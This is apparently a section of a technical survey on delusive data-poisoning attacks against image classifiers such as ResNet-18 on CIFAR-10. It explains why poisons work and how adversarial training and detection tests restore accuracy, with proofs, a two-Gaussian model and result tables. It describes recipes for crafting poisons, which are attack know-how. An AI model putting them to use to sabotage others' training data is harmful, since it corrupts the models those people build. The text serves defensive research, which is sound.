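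This account predicts that poisons do more damage when they reduce mutual information more. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of features, so the estimates use one-dimensional projections. For a ResNet-18, the estimate was 0.7122 on clean data, 0.6747 with ineffective random noise, 0.5871 with adversarial poisons and 0.5622 with autoregressive noise. The account therefore covers both adversarial poisons, which best fit the non-robust-feature explanation, and autoregressive noise, which is a counterexample to the linear-separability explanation.

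The rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the loss of mutual information was 0.78 across ten kinds of noise. But the ten included random noise, which was ineffective, and the group's own attack, which it designed to reduce mutual information. Without those two, the correlation is about 0.57, which is weak evidence from only eight attacks. For example, autoregressive noise reduced mutual information more than adversarial poisons did, but left the victim model with higher accuracy (17.41% compared with 11.21%).

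The account also predicts that poisons do less harm to shallow networks, whose features stay closer to the raw image. A two-layer fully connected network scored 56.15% after clean training, and neither adversarial poisons (55.78%) nor autoregressive noise (56.75%) had any real effect. Error-minimizing noise, however, reduced the same network's score to 32.50%, so depth matters much more for some attacks than for others.

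Adversarial perturbations are perfectly separable on their own, but a linear classifier fits only 62.40% of the images once the perturbations are added to photographs. To use the planted signal, the victim model apparently needs features like those of the deep network that generated the signal. Detecting autoregressive noise requires sliding filters, which a fully connected network lacks.

To test whether lower mutual information causes the damage, Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on it while crafting the noise. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62% with error-minimizing noise and from 11.21% to 10.01% with adversarial poisons. Their own attack replaces mutual information with a quantity that is easier to optimize. They derive an upper bound containing the term

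½·E[ log det Σ_y ],

where Σ_y is the covariance of the poisoned features within class y. If all poisoned cats have nearly the same features, those features can't reveal which original photograph each one came from. The attack therefore pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and it left a ResNet-18 with 9.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The derivation assumes that features within a class are roughly Gaussian. It also treats another term in the bound as constant, although that term depends on how the poisoner makes the noise, which the attack changes. A perturbation that gives each class a tight, separate cluster is also a shortcut that is very easy to learn, so the attack's success doesn't show that mutual information is the cause.

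The larger difficulty is that low mutual information describes a poisoned network without explaining how it got that way. A network that classifies nearly every poisoned image correctly and nearly every clean original wrongly must compute different features for the two, whether it learned frog patterns or random speckle, so low mutual information can't show which one it learned.

### Why an easy pattern wins

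Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest signal that predicts the label, explains why a network can learn a faint pattern and ignore everything else in a photograph. Yu and colleagues compare this to a known failure with natural photographs, in which networks that learned to recognize cows against grass failed when the grass was gone. The poisons show that networks will also rely on shortcuts that, unlike grass, are too faint for a person to notice.

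Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed autoregressive noise on the reasoning that a network learns an easy signal quickly but may learn a complicated one only after it has extracted useful content from the images. This prediction fits the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues well, since clean accuracy stayed low throughout training. It fits random and autoregressive noise less well, because clean accuracy rose before it fell. The bias toward easy signals seems to determine more reliably what the network finally uses than what it learns first.

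Whether a signal is simple also depends on the network. Random speckle is easy for a DenseNet to learn but apparently hard for an EfficientNet. A three-layer convolutional network can recognize autoregressive noise that a linear classifier cannot.

The simplicity of the planted signals also makes poisoned data easier to detect. Zhu, Yu and Gao propose training a linear classifier or a two-layer network on a suspect dataset and calling the dataset poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%. A linear classifier they trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached only 46.53%. With random crops and flips, the linear test often fails and the two-layer test is more reliable. A three-layer network fits clean data too well to be useful for detection.

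The linear test would miss some attacks even without crops and flips. In the table, adversarial poisons score 62.40%, which is below the threshold, and autoregressive images score 53.97%, almost the same as clean images at 53.94%. Under stronger augmentation, with colour changes and random greyscale, the two-layer test also fails, with a training accuracy of 27.28% on error-minimizing noise and 27.41% on clean data.

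Zhu, Yu and Gao propose another test that uses a deep network. They add 0.5 (half of the full range) to every colour value in the training images, then measure the network's accuracy on held-out images without the shift. A network that relies on natural content performs badly after this change, but one that relies on the planted pattern is barely affected. In a related experiment, networks trained on data poisoned with autoregressive noise correctly classified 99.82% of held-out poisoned images after the same shift.

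These tests don't measure whether a pattern occurs in clean photographs, since a dataset can fail them because of either random speckle or easily learned features of the wrong class. Zhu, Yu and Gao suggested in 2024 that unlearnable examples work because simple networks can fit them. In 2026, Zhu and Gao were among the researchers who proposed the mutual-information account, partly because linear shortcuts couldn't explain adversarial and autoregressive poisons.

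### Which attacks fit which explanation

Class-targeted adversarial poisons fit the non-robust-feature explanation best. Relabelling the poisons makes them useful, the victim's errors follow the classes the poisoner chose, and the victim's internal features improve as it trains. Some of the planted features may be robust, but they are still features of the clean data.

Class-wise random noise, Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, and autoregressive noise are arbitrary shortcuts, since they can be generated without natural images. They are counterexamples to any claim that delusive attacks work only by exploiting non-robust features of natural images.

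Error-minimizing noise is mostly an arbitrary shortcut. The poisoner computes it from the training images, but starts from a network with random weights, and victim models keep almost no useful features. NTGA is harder to classify because its perturbations are linearly separable, yet the victim's features improve during training and its clean accuracy stays at 40.78%. The victim is probably learning natural content alongside the noise. Perturbation-Induced Linearization falls between the two explanations because it takes directions that weakly predict the class in clean images and turns them into a pattern that is very easy to learn.

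A defender may not need to know whether a dataset's planted signals are non-robust features or arbitrary shortcuts, because adversarial training with the poisoner's perturbation budget makes both equally unreliable.

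## Why adversarial risk on poisoned data bounds error on clean data

Adversarial training works against either kind of signal because each clean image lies close to its poisoned copy. If the poisoner moves no image by more than ε, a model that is correct everywhere within ε of each poisoned image is also correct on the clean originals, whatever pattern the poisoner planted. Tao and colleagues proved a theorem that extends this argument to whole distributions.

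### Measuring how far the data has moved

The theorem uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞(D, D̂), between the clean distribution D and the poisoned distribution D̂. Each way of rearranging the probability in D to form D̂ has a longest move, and the distance is the smallest value that this longest move can take. Pydi and Jog (2022) state in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the distance is at most ε exactly when some rearrangement moves no probability further than ε, ignoring sets of probability zero.

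Moving a labelled image (x, y) to (x′, y′) costs

‖x − x′‖ if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise.

If a poisoner relabels even one cat as a dog, some probability mass must move from one label to the other, which makes the distance infinite. A delusive attack with budget ε is any D̂ with W∞(D, D̂) ≤ ε.

The more common Wasserstein distance averages the moves instead of taking the longest. Moving 1% of the images by a distance of 1 gives an average of 0.01 but an ∞-Wasserstein distance of 1. The ∞-Wasserstein distance suits delusive attacks better because the poisoner's budget limits the change to each image separately.

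### The theorem and its proof

If W∞(D, D̂) ≤ ε, then for every model θ,

R_nat(θ, D) ≤ max over D′ with W∞(D̂, D′) ≤ ε of R_nat(θ, D′) = R_adv(θ, D̂),

where the adversarial risk on the right uses radius ε. The proof has three steps.

1. Reversing a rearrangement gives moves of the same lengths, so W∞(D̂, D) = W∞(D, D̂) ≤ ε. The clean distribution D is therefore one of the distributions D′ in the ball around D̂.
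2. A maximum is at least as large as any value it ranges over. This gives the inequality.
3. To find the worst D′, move each poisoned image to the neighbour within ε where the model's loss is highest. The result lies in the ball, and its natural risk is R_adv(θ, D̂) by definition. No other D′ does worse, because each of its images comes from a poisoned image with the same label at most ε away, and its loss can't exceed that of the worst neighbour.

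For the third step, Tao and colleagues rely on a result from Staib and Jegelka's *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the same equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, conditions that ensure a worst neighbour exists. Pydi and Jog show that adversarial risk may be undefined for some very irregular classifiers, but this doesn't happen with a finite dataset.

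With a finite dataset, the inequality needs only one line. For each image,

L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ + δ, yᵢ),

because δ = −δᵢ is one of the allowed choices and takes the poisoned image back to the original. Averaging over the images gives the bound. The equality in the full theorem adds that nobody can improve the bound knowing only D̂ and ε, since some possible clean distribution reaches it.

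The theorem holds for any loss, including the error rate, and for any architecture. It also explains why standard and adversarial training on poisoned data produce such different models. The ResNet-18 of Fowl and colleagues misclassified about 94% of the clean originals. Its adversarial error on the poisoned images must be at least as high, so this network would be a very bad solution for adversarial training.

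### Three points on a line

Suppose the clean data consists of two cats at positions 0 and 4 and a dog at 7. The poisoner has a budget of 1 and shifts everything to the right, so the cats are at 1 and 5 and the dog is at 8. The defender picks a threshold and calls everything below it a cat and everything above it a dog.

| Threshold | Error on poisoned points | Error on clean points | Adversarial error on poisoned points, radius 1 |
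|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

All three thresholds classify the poisoned points perfectly, so a defender who looks only at error on those points might choose 7.5 and misclassify the clean dog. The adversarial error at 7.5 is above zero because the poisoned dog at 8 can move back to 7, where the threshold misclassifies it. The adversarial error is also above zero at 5.5, even though that threshold makes no mistakes on the clean points, because as far as the defender knows, the cat at 5 could have come from 6. Since adversarial error is an upper bound on clean error, a defender who relies on it may reject good models, but any model with zero adversarial error also has zero clean error.

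### The defender's radius and metric

The guarantee requires a defence budget at least as large as the attack budget. With a defence budget of 0.4, the poisoned dog can only move back to 7.6, so the threshold at 7.5 has no adversarial error but still misclassifies the clean dog.

A defence radius smaller than the attack radius loses the guarantee but may still work. Tao and colleagues varied the defence radius for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 attack radius of 0.5. The best defence radius was about 0.4 against optimized patterns shared by a whole class and about 0.25 against perturbations computed separately for each image. A defence radius of about 0.1 was enough to remove much of the damage from class-wise random noise.

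The guarantee still holds when the radius is too large, but it is less useful. At radius 2, an adversary can move both the poisoned cat at 5 and the dog at 8 to 6.5, so every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 1/3. As Pydi and Jog note, zero adversarial risk is possible only if the classes are at least twice the radius apart. A defender who also wants robust accuracy at radius ε on clean data needs a training radius of 2ε, since the poison and the later attack can each move an image by ε.

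The defender must also measure distance in a way that covers the attacker's changes. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 does not contain every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, since some have an ℓ2 norm more than three times that radius. The ℓ∞ ball does not contain the ℓ2 ball either, because an ℓ2 attacker could change a single colour value by 0.5, which exceeds 8/255.

Tao and colleagues showed that the metric matters using MNIST-CIFAR, a two-class dataset in which each image has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in the first class show a 0 and a car, and images in the second show a 1 and a truck. Normally trained networks use only the digit. When the digits in the test images are random, a ResNet-50 classifies 48.9% correctly, which is no better than guessing.

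Tao and colleagues treated the digits as a delusive perturbation of the photographs. Earlier researchers had adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on this dataset with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 over the whole image, but it scored only 49.2%. Tao and colleagues instead let the inner maximization change the digit freely but not the photograph, and accuracy with random digits rose to 88.6%. The result supports the theorem, but Tao and colleagues knew which half of the image contained the shortcut, and a defender facing an unknown poison usually wouldn't know where the shortcut is.

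### From the training images to new ones

The theorem compares distributions, but the defender has only a finite training set. By the argument above, low adversarial loss on the poisoned training images still guarantees low loss on their clean originals. This rules out the failure seen in Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18.

The bound doesn't rule out ordinary overfitting. A network could be correct everywhere near its training images and still misclassify new ones, whether or not the training data was poisoned. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence relies on generalization and suggest bounding this error as future work.

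The theorem also assumes that the poisoned training set is a sample from some distribution, which fits the usual practice of training on shuffled images. If the defender treats the examples as a sequence, an attacker could build perturbations that exploit the dependence between consecutive examples, and the theorem doesn't cover such attacks.

### A bound for a given model

The theorem applies to every model, including useless ones. A network that labels every image "cat" has 90% error on clean CIFAR-10 images and 90% adversarial error on poisoned ones, which satisfies the inequality. The theorem guarantees low clean error only if the defender finds a model with low adversarial risk on the poisoned data.

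The poisoner can make this impossible even with a budget no larger than the defender's. Suppose the poisoner moves the cat from 4 to 5 and the dog from 7 to 6, and leaves the other cat alone. A perturbation of radius 1 can now move either of these two points to the other's position, so no classifier has an adversarial error below 1/3. Thresholds of 6.5 and 7.5 both reach this minimum, so minimizing adversarial error gives the defender no reason to prefer 6.5, even though only 6.5 classifies the clean dog correctly.

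This can't happen if the clean classes are more than 4ε apart, because the poisoner can bring them closer by at most 2ε. But separation only means that a suitable classifier exists, not that a particular architecture can represent it, that gradient descent will find it, or that it will generalize.

Robust classification is hard even without a poison. For the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, the adversarial error would only bound the clean error at about 25%, almost four times the actual 6.4%. This bound isn't strict, because measured robust accuracy is only an estimate. Tao and colleagues suggest replacing PGD with certified training, which uses provable limits on the adversarial loss.

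Tao and colleagues proved that adversarial training on poisoned data minimizes an upper bound on clean error. A lower bound on its success would need assumptions about training that they do not make. Zhu, Yu and Gao therefore overstate the theorem when they cite it as proof that unlearnable examples fail whenever the defence budget is at least as large as the poison budget.

### Farokhi's regularizer

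A year earlier, Farokhi (2020) gave a related guarantee without an inner maximization in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*. The poisoner supplies a fraction β of the training examples from another distribution Q and can change both their inputs and their labels. Farokhi assumes that the clean distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data, using the version of the distance that measures how far probability mass moves on average.

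If moving an example by a distance of 1 changes the model's loss by at most L(θ), then moving the data by ρ on average changes the average loss by at most ρ·L(θ). Therefore

clean loss ≤ training loss + ρ·L(θ).

The defender minimizes the right-hand side. For linear regression, L(θ) depends on the size of the model's weights, so the defence becomes a familiar penalty on large weights. The bound applies to any model whose loss has a finite L(θ), and Farokhi also works out the penalty for logistic regression, although Tao and colleagues describe the result as limited to linear regression. For deep networks, L(θ) is hard to compute and can be large enough to make the bound useless.

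Farokhi's bound also covers more attacks than the theorem of Tao and colleagues. In the three-point example, a poisoner with an average budget of 1 could move the dog by 3 and leave both cats alone. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* shows that, for the same radius, the worst-case risk under an average budget is at least as high as under a limit on every move, so covering these extra attacks makes the bound looser.

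Farokhi accounts for the finite sample, which Tao and colleagues do not address. The radius ρ must be at least β times the distance between Q and the clean distribution, plus a sampling error that shrinks like n^(−1/p) for large n, where p is the total number of inputs and outputs. With the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and one label, halving this error would take about 10⁹²⁵ times as many images. Adversarially trained networks must therefore generalize for reasons that this kind of bound doesn't capture.

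The experiments used small tabular datasets, such as one of 1,599 red wines with 11 measurements each. Farokhi replaced the measurements of some wines with random values, or set their quality scores to 10. The penalty helped when the share of corrupted records was large and lowered performance without an attack. These corruptions are much cruder than a delusive attack, so the results provide little evidence about image poisons.

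### How large a poison defeats a given defence

Zhu, Yu and Gao asked how large a poison has to be to leave a usable shortcut after adversarial training with radius r. If one linear classifier correctly labels every point within r of every poisoned image, a network can reach zero adversarial error on the poisoned data without learning anything about the photographs.

Zhu, Yu and Gao's simplest construction starts with a class-wise pattern of +g and −g values that is strong enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes. The poisoner then increases the magnitude of every value from g to g + r. To make an image look like another class, the defender's inner maximization has to change the colour values where the two classes' patterns differ, and it can reduce the pattern there by at most r. Zhu, Yu and Gao prove that the linear classifier can still separate the classes, so a poison budget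 of r + g is enough.

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the formula guarantees a suitable g only when the pattern's size is at least about 73/255. The value found in experiments is much smaller, since a random pattern of size 8/255 separated nearly all the training images. By the same argument, with a pattern of size 16/255, some linear classifier would stay correct on those images under every perturbation of up to 8/255.

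Another of their results puts the sufficient poison budget at 4r, provided that

e^(−dr²/8) + e^(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC),

where d is the number of colour values, N the number of images and C the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, this requires r to be at least about 48/255, so the poison could be as large as 193/255 and would be plainly visible. The rule of four therefore has no proof at the budgets that researchers normally use.

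A third result gives a minimum poison budget. Suppose every linear classifier has an average hinge loss of at least μ₁ on the clean data, but one classifier reaches a combined loss and weight penalty of at most μ₂ < μ₁ on the poisoned data. Then at least one perturbation must be at least as large as μ₁ / (2μ₂(C − 1)), because small perturbations can't change a linear classifier's scores much unless its weights are large. This bound applies only to linear shortcuts, and autoregressive noise works without a linear shortcut.

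Zhu, Yu and Gao also trained networks at different defence radii on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 8/255 and no data augmentation. The table gives accuracy on clean test images for sample-wise error-minimizing noise and for a class-wise pattern of 16 uniform blocks.

| Defence radius | Error-minimizing noise | Block pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.09% | 19.86% |
| 2/255 | 10.13% | 29.57% |
| 3/255 | 18.64% | 50.09% |
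| 4/255 | 69.92% | 72.13% |
| 6/255 | 76.53% | 77.03% |
| 8/255 | 72.13% | 72.65% |
| 16/255 | 61.70% | 62.78% |

They present the failure at 2/255 as confirmation of the rule of four, and attribute the recovery at 6/255 to the small gap of 2/255 remaining between the two budgets. That explanation doesn't fit the result at 4/255. Error-minimizing noise with a budget of 4/255 makes 99.87% of the training images linearly separable, so a remaining gap of 4/255 should be enough to defeat the defence, yet accuracy is close to 70%. This is probably because the proofs concern the best poison for a given radius, and these two poisons weren't designed to withstand adversarial training.

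The two sets of results are compatible because they apply to different budgets. If the defence radius r is at least the poison budget, the theorem of Tao and colleagues rules out the linear shortcut, because a linear classifier with zero adversarial error on the poisoned images would also classify every clean image correctly, whereas linear classifiers classify only about half of CIFAR-10 correctly. If r is well below the poison budget, a shortcut can survive. For a poison budget of 8/255 and an r of 4/255 or 6/255, neither result settles the outcome, which depends on how the poisoner made the perturbations.

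## A two-Gaussian model of poisoning and adversarial training

The bound on clean error holds for every classifier, so it doesn't show which one the defender will end up with. Tao and colleagues determined which one for an artificial dataset simple enough that the best classifiers with and without adversarial training have exact formulas.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d + 1 numerical features. The first feature has mean y, and each of the other d features has mean ηy for some small η. Each feature has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ.

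With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the sign of the first feature matches the label 84.1% of the time. The sign of any single weak feature matches it only 50.4% of the time, but the 10,000 weak features together are as informative as the first feature.

The poisoner may shift each feature by up to 2η = 0.02, a fiftieth of the noise. This is enough to turn a mean of ηy into −ηy, so the weak features are non-robust. The first feature is robust because its mean can shrink only from y to 0.98y.

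*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a close variant of this set-up to study adversarial examples. In that version, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and an attacker with a budget of 2η can make the weak features look as if they came from the other class. The paper proves that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy against this attacker. Tao and colleagues applied the same shift to the training data.

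They considered two poisons, both of which leave the first feature alone. One reverses the weak features, giving them mean −ηy, which corresponds to raising a crafting model's loss. The other strengthens them to 3ηy, which corresponds to lowering it. The best classifier for clean data has only positive weights, so the perturbation that lowers its loss the most moves every feature by 2η towards y, and the one that raises its loss the most moves every feature by 2η away from y. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) derives the loss-lowering case formally and extends the model to robust accuracy. Unlike the two poisons, these perturbations also shift the first feature by 0.02, but in this example that changes the victim's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

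### The best classifier for each distribution

Let m be the list of feature means in the training data for y = +1. The means for y = −1 are −m. The log ratio of the two classes' probability densities at x is 2m·x/σ², so the best classifier predicts the sign of m·x, using the training means as its weights.

To find its clean accuracy, let μ = (1, η, …, η) be the clean means. On clean data, the score y·(m·x) has mean m·μ and standard deviation σ‖m‖, and the classifier is right whenever the score is positive. Its accuracy is therefore

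Φ( m·μ / (σ‖m‖) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With s = dη², this gives the following results for σ = 1 and η = 0.01.

| Training data | Weights | Clean accuracy | d = 10,000 | d = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, η, …, η) | Φ( √(1 + s) / σ ) | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Strengthened | (1, 3η, …, 3η) | Φ( (1 + 3s) / (σ√(1 + 9s)) ) | 89.7% | 97.1% |
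| Reversed | (1, −η, …, −η) | Φ( (1 − s) / (σ√(1 + s)) ) | 50.0% | 15.9% |

Tao and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that the order in the table holds for any η > 0. The clean error is lowest after training on clean data, higher after training on strengthened features, and highest after training on reversed features.

As with images, testing on held-out poisoned data would not reveal the damage. On data from its own training distribution, the classifier trained on reversed features is 92.1% accurate, the same as a clean classifier on clean data. The classifier trained on strengthened features is 99.9% accurate on its own distribution.

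Reversal pushes accuracy below 50% once s exceeds 1, which is when the weak features together carry more information than the strong one.

### Why opposite perturbations both do harm

The best classifier for clean data gives each weak feature η times the weight of the strong one. A poison that changes this ratio in either direction makes the classifier worse on clean data.

At d = 10,000, the strong feature adds 1 to the clean classifier's average score, with noise of standard deviation 1. The weak features together also add 1, with the same noise. The total score has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, a ratio of 1.41.

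Strengthening triples the weight of the weak features. They now add 3 to the average score on clean data, for a total of 4, but their noise also triples. The combined noise is √10, so the ratio of average score to noise falls to 1.26. The victim relies too heavily on one of two equally good sources and loses some of the benefit of averaging them. The loss of accuracy is small because the weak features still point to the right class.

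After reversal, the weak features subtract 1 from the average score instead of adding it, so the total is zero and the victim performs at chance. Each extra weak feature makes this worse by adding evidence for the wrong class.

The accuracy formula depends on the angle between the victim's weights and the clean means. For a poison budget of 2η, strengthening turns the weights by at most 30° and lowers accuracy by at most about 3.5 percentage points, whatever the values of η and d. Reversal turns the weights by 90° at d = 10,000 and by 120° at d = 30,000.

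Strengthening the weak features can still leave the victim less accurate than ignoring them would. As the number of weak features, d, grows from zero, the victim's accuracy falls from 84.1% to 82.7% at about 1,100 features and then rises. It returns to 84.1% only at about 3,300.

A limit of 3.5 points is far too low for real images. Hypocritical perturbations lower a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 33 points. One likely reason is that the poisoner's budget on images is much more than twice the natural strength of the features being changed. If η is only 0.001 and the budget is still 0.02, with d = 10,000, accuracy is 84.3% after clean training, 69.9% after strengthening and 64.7% after reversal. The direction of the shift matters much less because the shift is 20 times as large as the natural mean. This fits Tao and colleagues' explanation of hypocritical perturbations on images,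 which is that the added features are relatively sparse in clean data.

### Adversarial training as shrinkage

Now suppose the defender uses adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget r. The worst perturbation lowers the score of a linear classifier with weights w by r·Σ|wᵢ|, so the defender wants the weights that maximize

( Σ wᵢmᵢ − r·Σ |wᵢ| ) / (σ‖w‖).

A weight with the same sign as its feature's mean contributes |wᵢ|·(|mᵢ| − r) to the numerator. If |mᵢ| is smaller than r, this is negative for any weight other than zero, so the best choice is to drop the feature. If |mᵢ| is larger than r, the feature counts as if its mean were closer to zero by r. The best weights are therefore

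wᵢ = sign(mᵢ) · max(|mᵢ| − r, 0).

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives it for linear classifiers in two-class Gaussian problems, and Tao and colleagues prove it for the two poisons.

With r = 2η = 0.02, the effect on each poison at d = 10,000 is as follows.

| Training data | Weights after standard training | Clean accuracy | Weights after adversarial training | Clean accuracy |
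|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | (1, −0.01, …) | 50.0% | (0.98, 0, …) | 84.1% |
| Strengthened | (1, 0.03, …) | 89.7% | (0.98, 0.01, …) | 92.1% |

The reversed features have means of size 0.01, below the threshold, so adversarial training removes them and leaves only the strong feature. Accuracy is then 84.1% for any d. Adversarial training shrinks the means of the strengthened features from 0.03 to 0.01, their natural size, so the classifier is almost identical to one trained normally on clean data.

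Theorem 3 states that for 0 < η < 1/3, adversarial training on either poisoned distribution gives a lower clean error than standard training on the same distribution. The upper limit on η matters only when the poison strengthens the weak features. In that case, adversarial training gives each weak feature η/(1 − 2η) times the weight of the robust feature, and standard training gives it 3η times that weight. The correct ratio is η, and adversarial training is closer to it when η < 1/3. At η = 1/3 the two methods give the same ratio, because the poison has made every weak feature as strong as the robust one.

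In the reversed case, the remaining gap between 84.1% and 92.1% comes from adversarial training, not from the poison. If the defender used adversarial training with the same budget on clean data, the weak features would again have means of 0.01, below the threshold of 0.02, and accuracy would again be 84.1%. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy in this way, and the drop grows with the number of useful features that the defender gives up. At d = 30,000, the drop is 13.6 points.

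Strengthening the weak features protects them from this loss, so adversarial training on the poisoned data gives higher clean accuracy than adversarial training on clean data. On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues measured a small gain, from 85.18% to 86.74%, though one of their loss-raising poisons produced a similar gain.

The general bound from Theorem 1 is nearly exact here. After adversarial training on reversed features, the adversarial error on the poisoned data is 16.4% and the clean error is 15.9%. After standard training, these errors are 50.6% and 50.0%.

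Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence for shrinkage on real data when they trained linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to features whose correlation fell below a certain level.

### What the model leaves out

Shrinkage depends on measuring the attacker's budget in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget r lowers a linear classifier's score by r‖w‖, which reduces the ratio of score to noise by r/σ for every choice of weights, so the best weights are the same as without an attacker. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for two equally common Gaussian classes, the best standard classifier is also the best robust one under an ℓ2 budget. In this model, ℓ2 adversarial training would therefore leave a poison's effect unchanged. Yet on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues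 found that ℓ2 adversarial training substantially improved accuracy for all five of their own poisons. Something other than shrinking separate features must contribute to the defence in deep networks.

Deep networks differ from the model in computing nonlinear features. Zhu and colleagues report that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 score over 30% on clean images, while deep networks fall to as little as 10%. A small change to the input can grow through the layers of a deep network, but in a linear classifier its effect is limited by the size of the weights. The noise in the model is also independent across features, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) notes that the best weights for correlated noise are Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is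 the covariance matrix. A faint pattern can then get a large weight if natural images vary little in its direction.

Every feature in the model predicts the label in clean data, so the analysis doesn't cover arbitrary patterns such as random speckle. Setting η to zero extends the same calculation to these patterns. If the poisoner gives 10,000 meaningless features a mean of 0.02y, the victim's accuracy on clean data falls from 84.1% to 67.3%, because those features add only noise there. With more such features, accuracy approaches 50% but never goes below it. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 shrinks the planted means to zero and restores accuracy to 84.1%.

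The model also assumes that the poisoner perturbs every example. If half the data were clean and half had reversed features, the weak features would cancel out, and no classifier could exceed 84.1% accuracy, although the clean half alone would allow 92.1%. Networks seem to behave differently. Liu and colleagues got 88.56% accuracy when they trained a network on only the clean 40% of a dataset, and adding the perturbed 60% made almost no difference. Presumably the network can tell perturbed images from clean ones and learn a separate rule for each, which is impossible in the Gaussian model because the two kinds of example overlap too much.

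The formulas assume unlimited data. A victim with n examples estimates each mean with a typical error of σ/√n. For n = 1,000 this is about 0.03, three times the true mean of a weak feature. If the victim used these estimates as weights, accuracy at d = 10,000 would fall from 92.1% to about 72% even without poison. Shrinking each estimate by 0.02 would still leave many features that seem useful mostly by chance. Tsipras and colleagues point out that brittle features can arise from noise in this way. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) studies how much data robust classification needs in similar Gaussian problems.

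Finally, the model assumes training finds the best weights. The best classifier always uses the strong feature, no matter how many weak features the poisoner alters. In practice, simplicity bias can lead a network to ignore the photographs almost completely. Tao and colleagues also cite gradient starvation, in which gradient descent learns some useful features but not others. The Gaussian model contains no training procedure, so it can't reproduce either effect or explain why the same random patterns harm some architectures much more than others.

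## How much accuracy adversarial training and cheaper defences restore

In experiments on real networks, as in the Gaussian model, adversarial training restores most of the accuracy that a delusive attack destroys. Most of the remaining loss is the drop in accuracy that adversarial training also causes on clean data. Several defences that need less compute now restore more accuracy on CIFAR-10, but some work only against particular kinds of perturbation.

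### Six poisons and one defence

Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on six poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, one made with DeepConfuse and five with their own recipes, P1 to P5. The first four recipes use a crafting model trained on clean data. The poisons and the defence all had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Poison | Perturbation | One for each | Standard training | Adversarial training |
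|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| P1 | Lowers the loss on a wrong class, chosen by a fixed rule | Image | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| P2 | Lowers the loss on the true class (hypocritical) | Image | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| P3 | Same aim as P1 | Class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| P4 | Same aim as P2 | Class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| P5 | Random noise | Class | 10.12% | 84.57% |
| DeepConfuse | Output of a trained auto-encoder | Image | 15.76% | 82.84% |

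Adversarial training's search for the worst perturbation is essential to restoring accuracy. When Tao and colleagues replaced it with fresh random noise of up to 8/255 during training, accuracy stayed below 18% on four of the poisons and reached 27.56% on P5 and 63.36% on P2. Random changes to thousands of colour values mostly cancel out in a network's response, so they rarely hide a planted pattern.

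Two variants of adversarial training also restore accuracy. Friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the network misclassifies an image instead of maximizing the loss, averaged 86.2% accuracy over the six poisons, compared with 84.6% for standard adversarial training. Another variant, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, averaged 81.6%.

Tao and colleagues also tested a self-supervised task in which a network learns features by predicting an image's rotation. The poisons disrupted this task too, and adversarial training again helped. In one of these tests, it produced slightly better features than standard training on clean images.

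### The poison's cost and the defence's cost

On unpoisoned data, adversarial training lowers accuracy from 94.62% to 85.18%, a loss of 9.4 points. On the six poisoned datasets, accuracy after adversarial training averages only about half a point below 85.18%, so the defence itself accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap from 94.62%. Results for individual poisons range from 2.3 points below 85.18% to 1.6 points above it. Some of these small differences may be due to chance, since Tao and colleagues give a single figure for each combination.

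Two other groups got similar results with their own attacks. After adversarial training, Fowl and colleagues measured 83.01% accuracy on their class-targeted poison, and Huang and colleagues measured about 85% on error-minimizing noise. Their networks had reached 94.56% and 94.95%, respectively, with standard training on clean data, so the losses appear to be 10 to 12 points. If adversarial training on clean data lowers their networks' accuracy about as much as it does for Tao and colleagues, the poison accounts for at most two points of the loss.

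Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) found somewhat less recovery in *APBench*, a benchmark that runs nine attacks against many defences under common training settings. Accuracy after adversarial training was 82.51% on error-minimizing noise, 79.92% on the poison of Fowl and colleagues and 76.85% on DeepConfuse. Their main comparison doesn't include a network adversarially trained on clean data, so we can't tell from it how much of this shortfall comes from the poison. The six-point gap between the two DeepConfuse results suggests that training details matter at least as much as the choice of poison.

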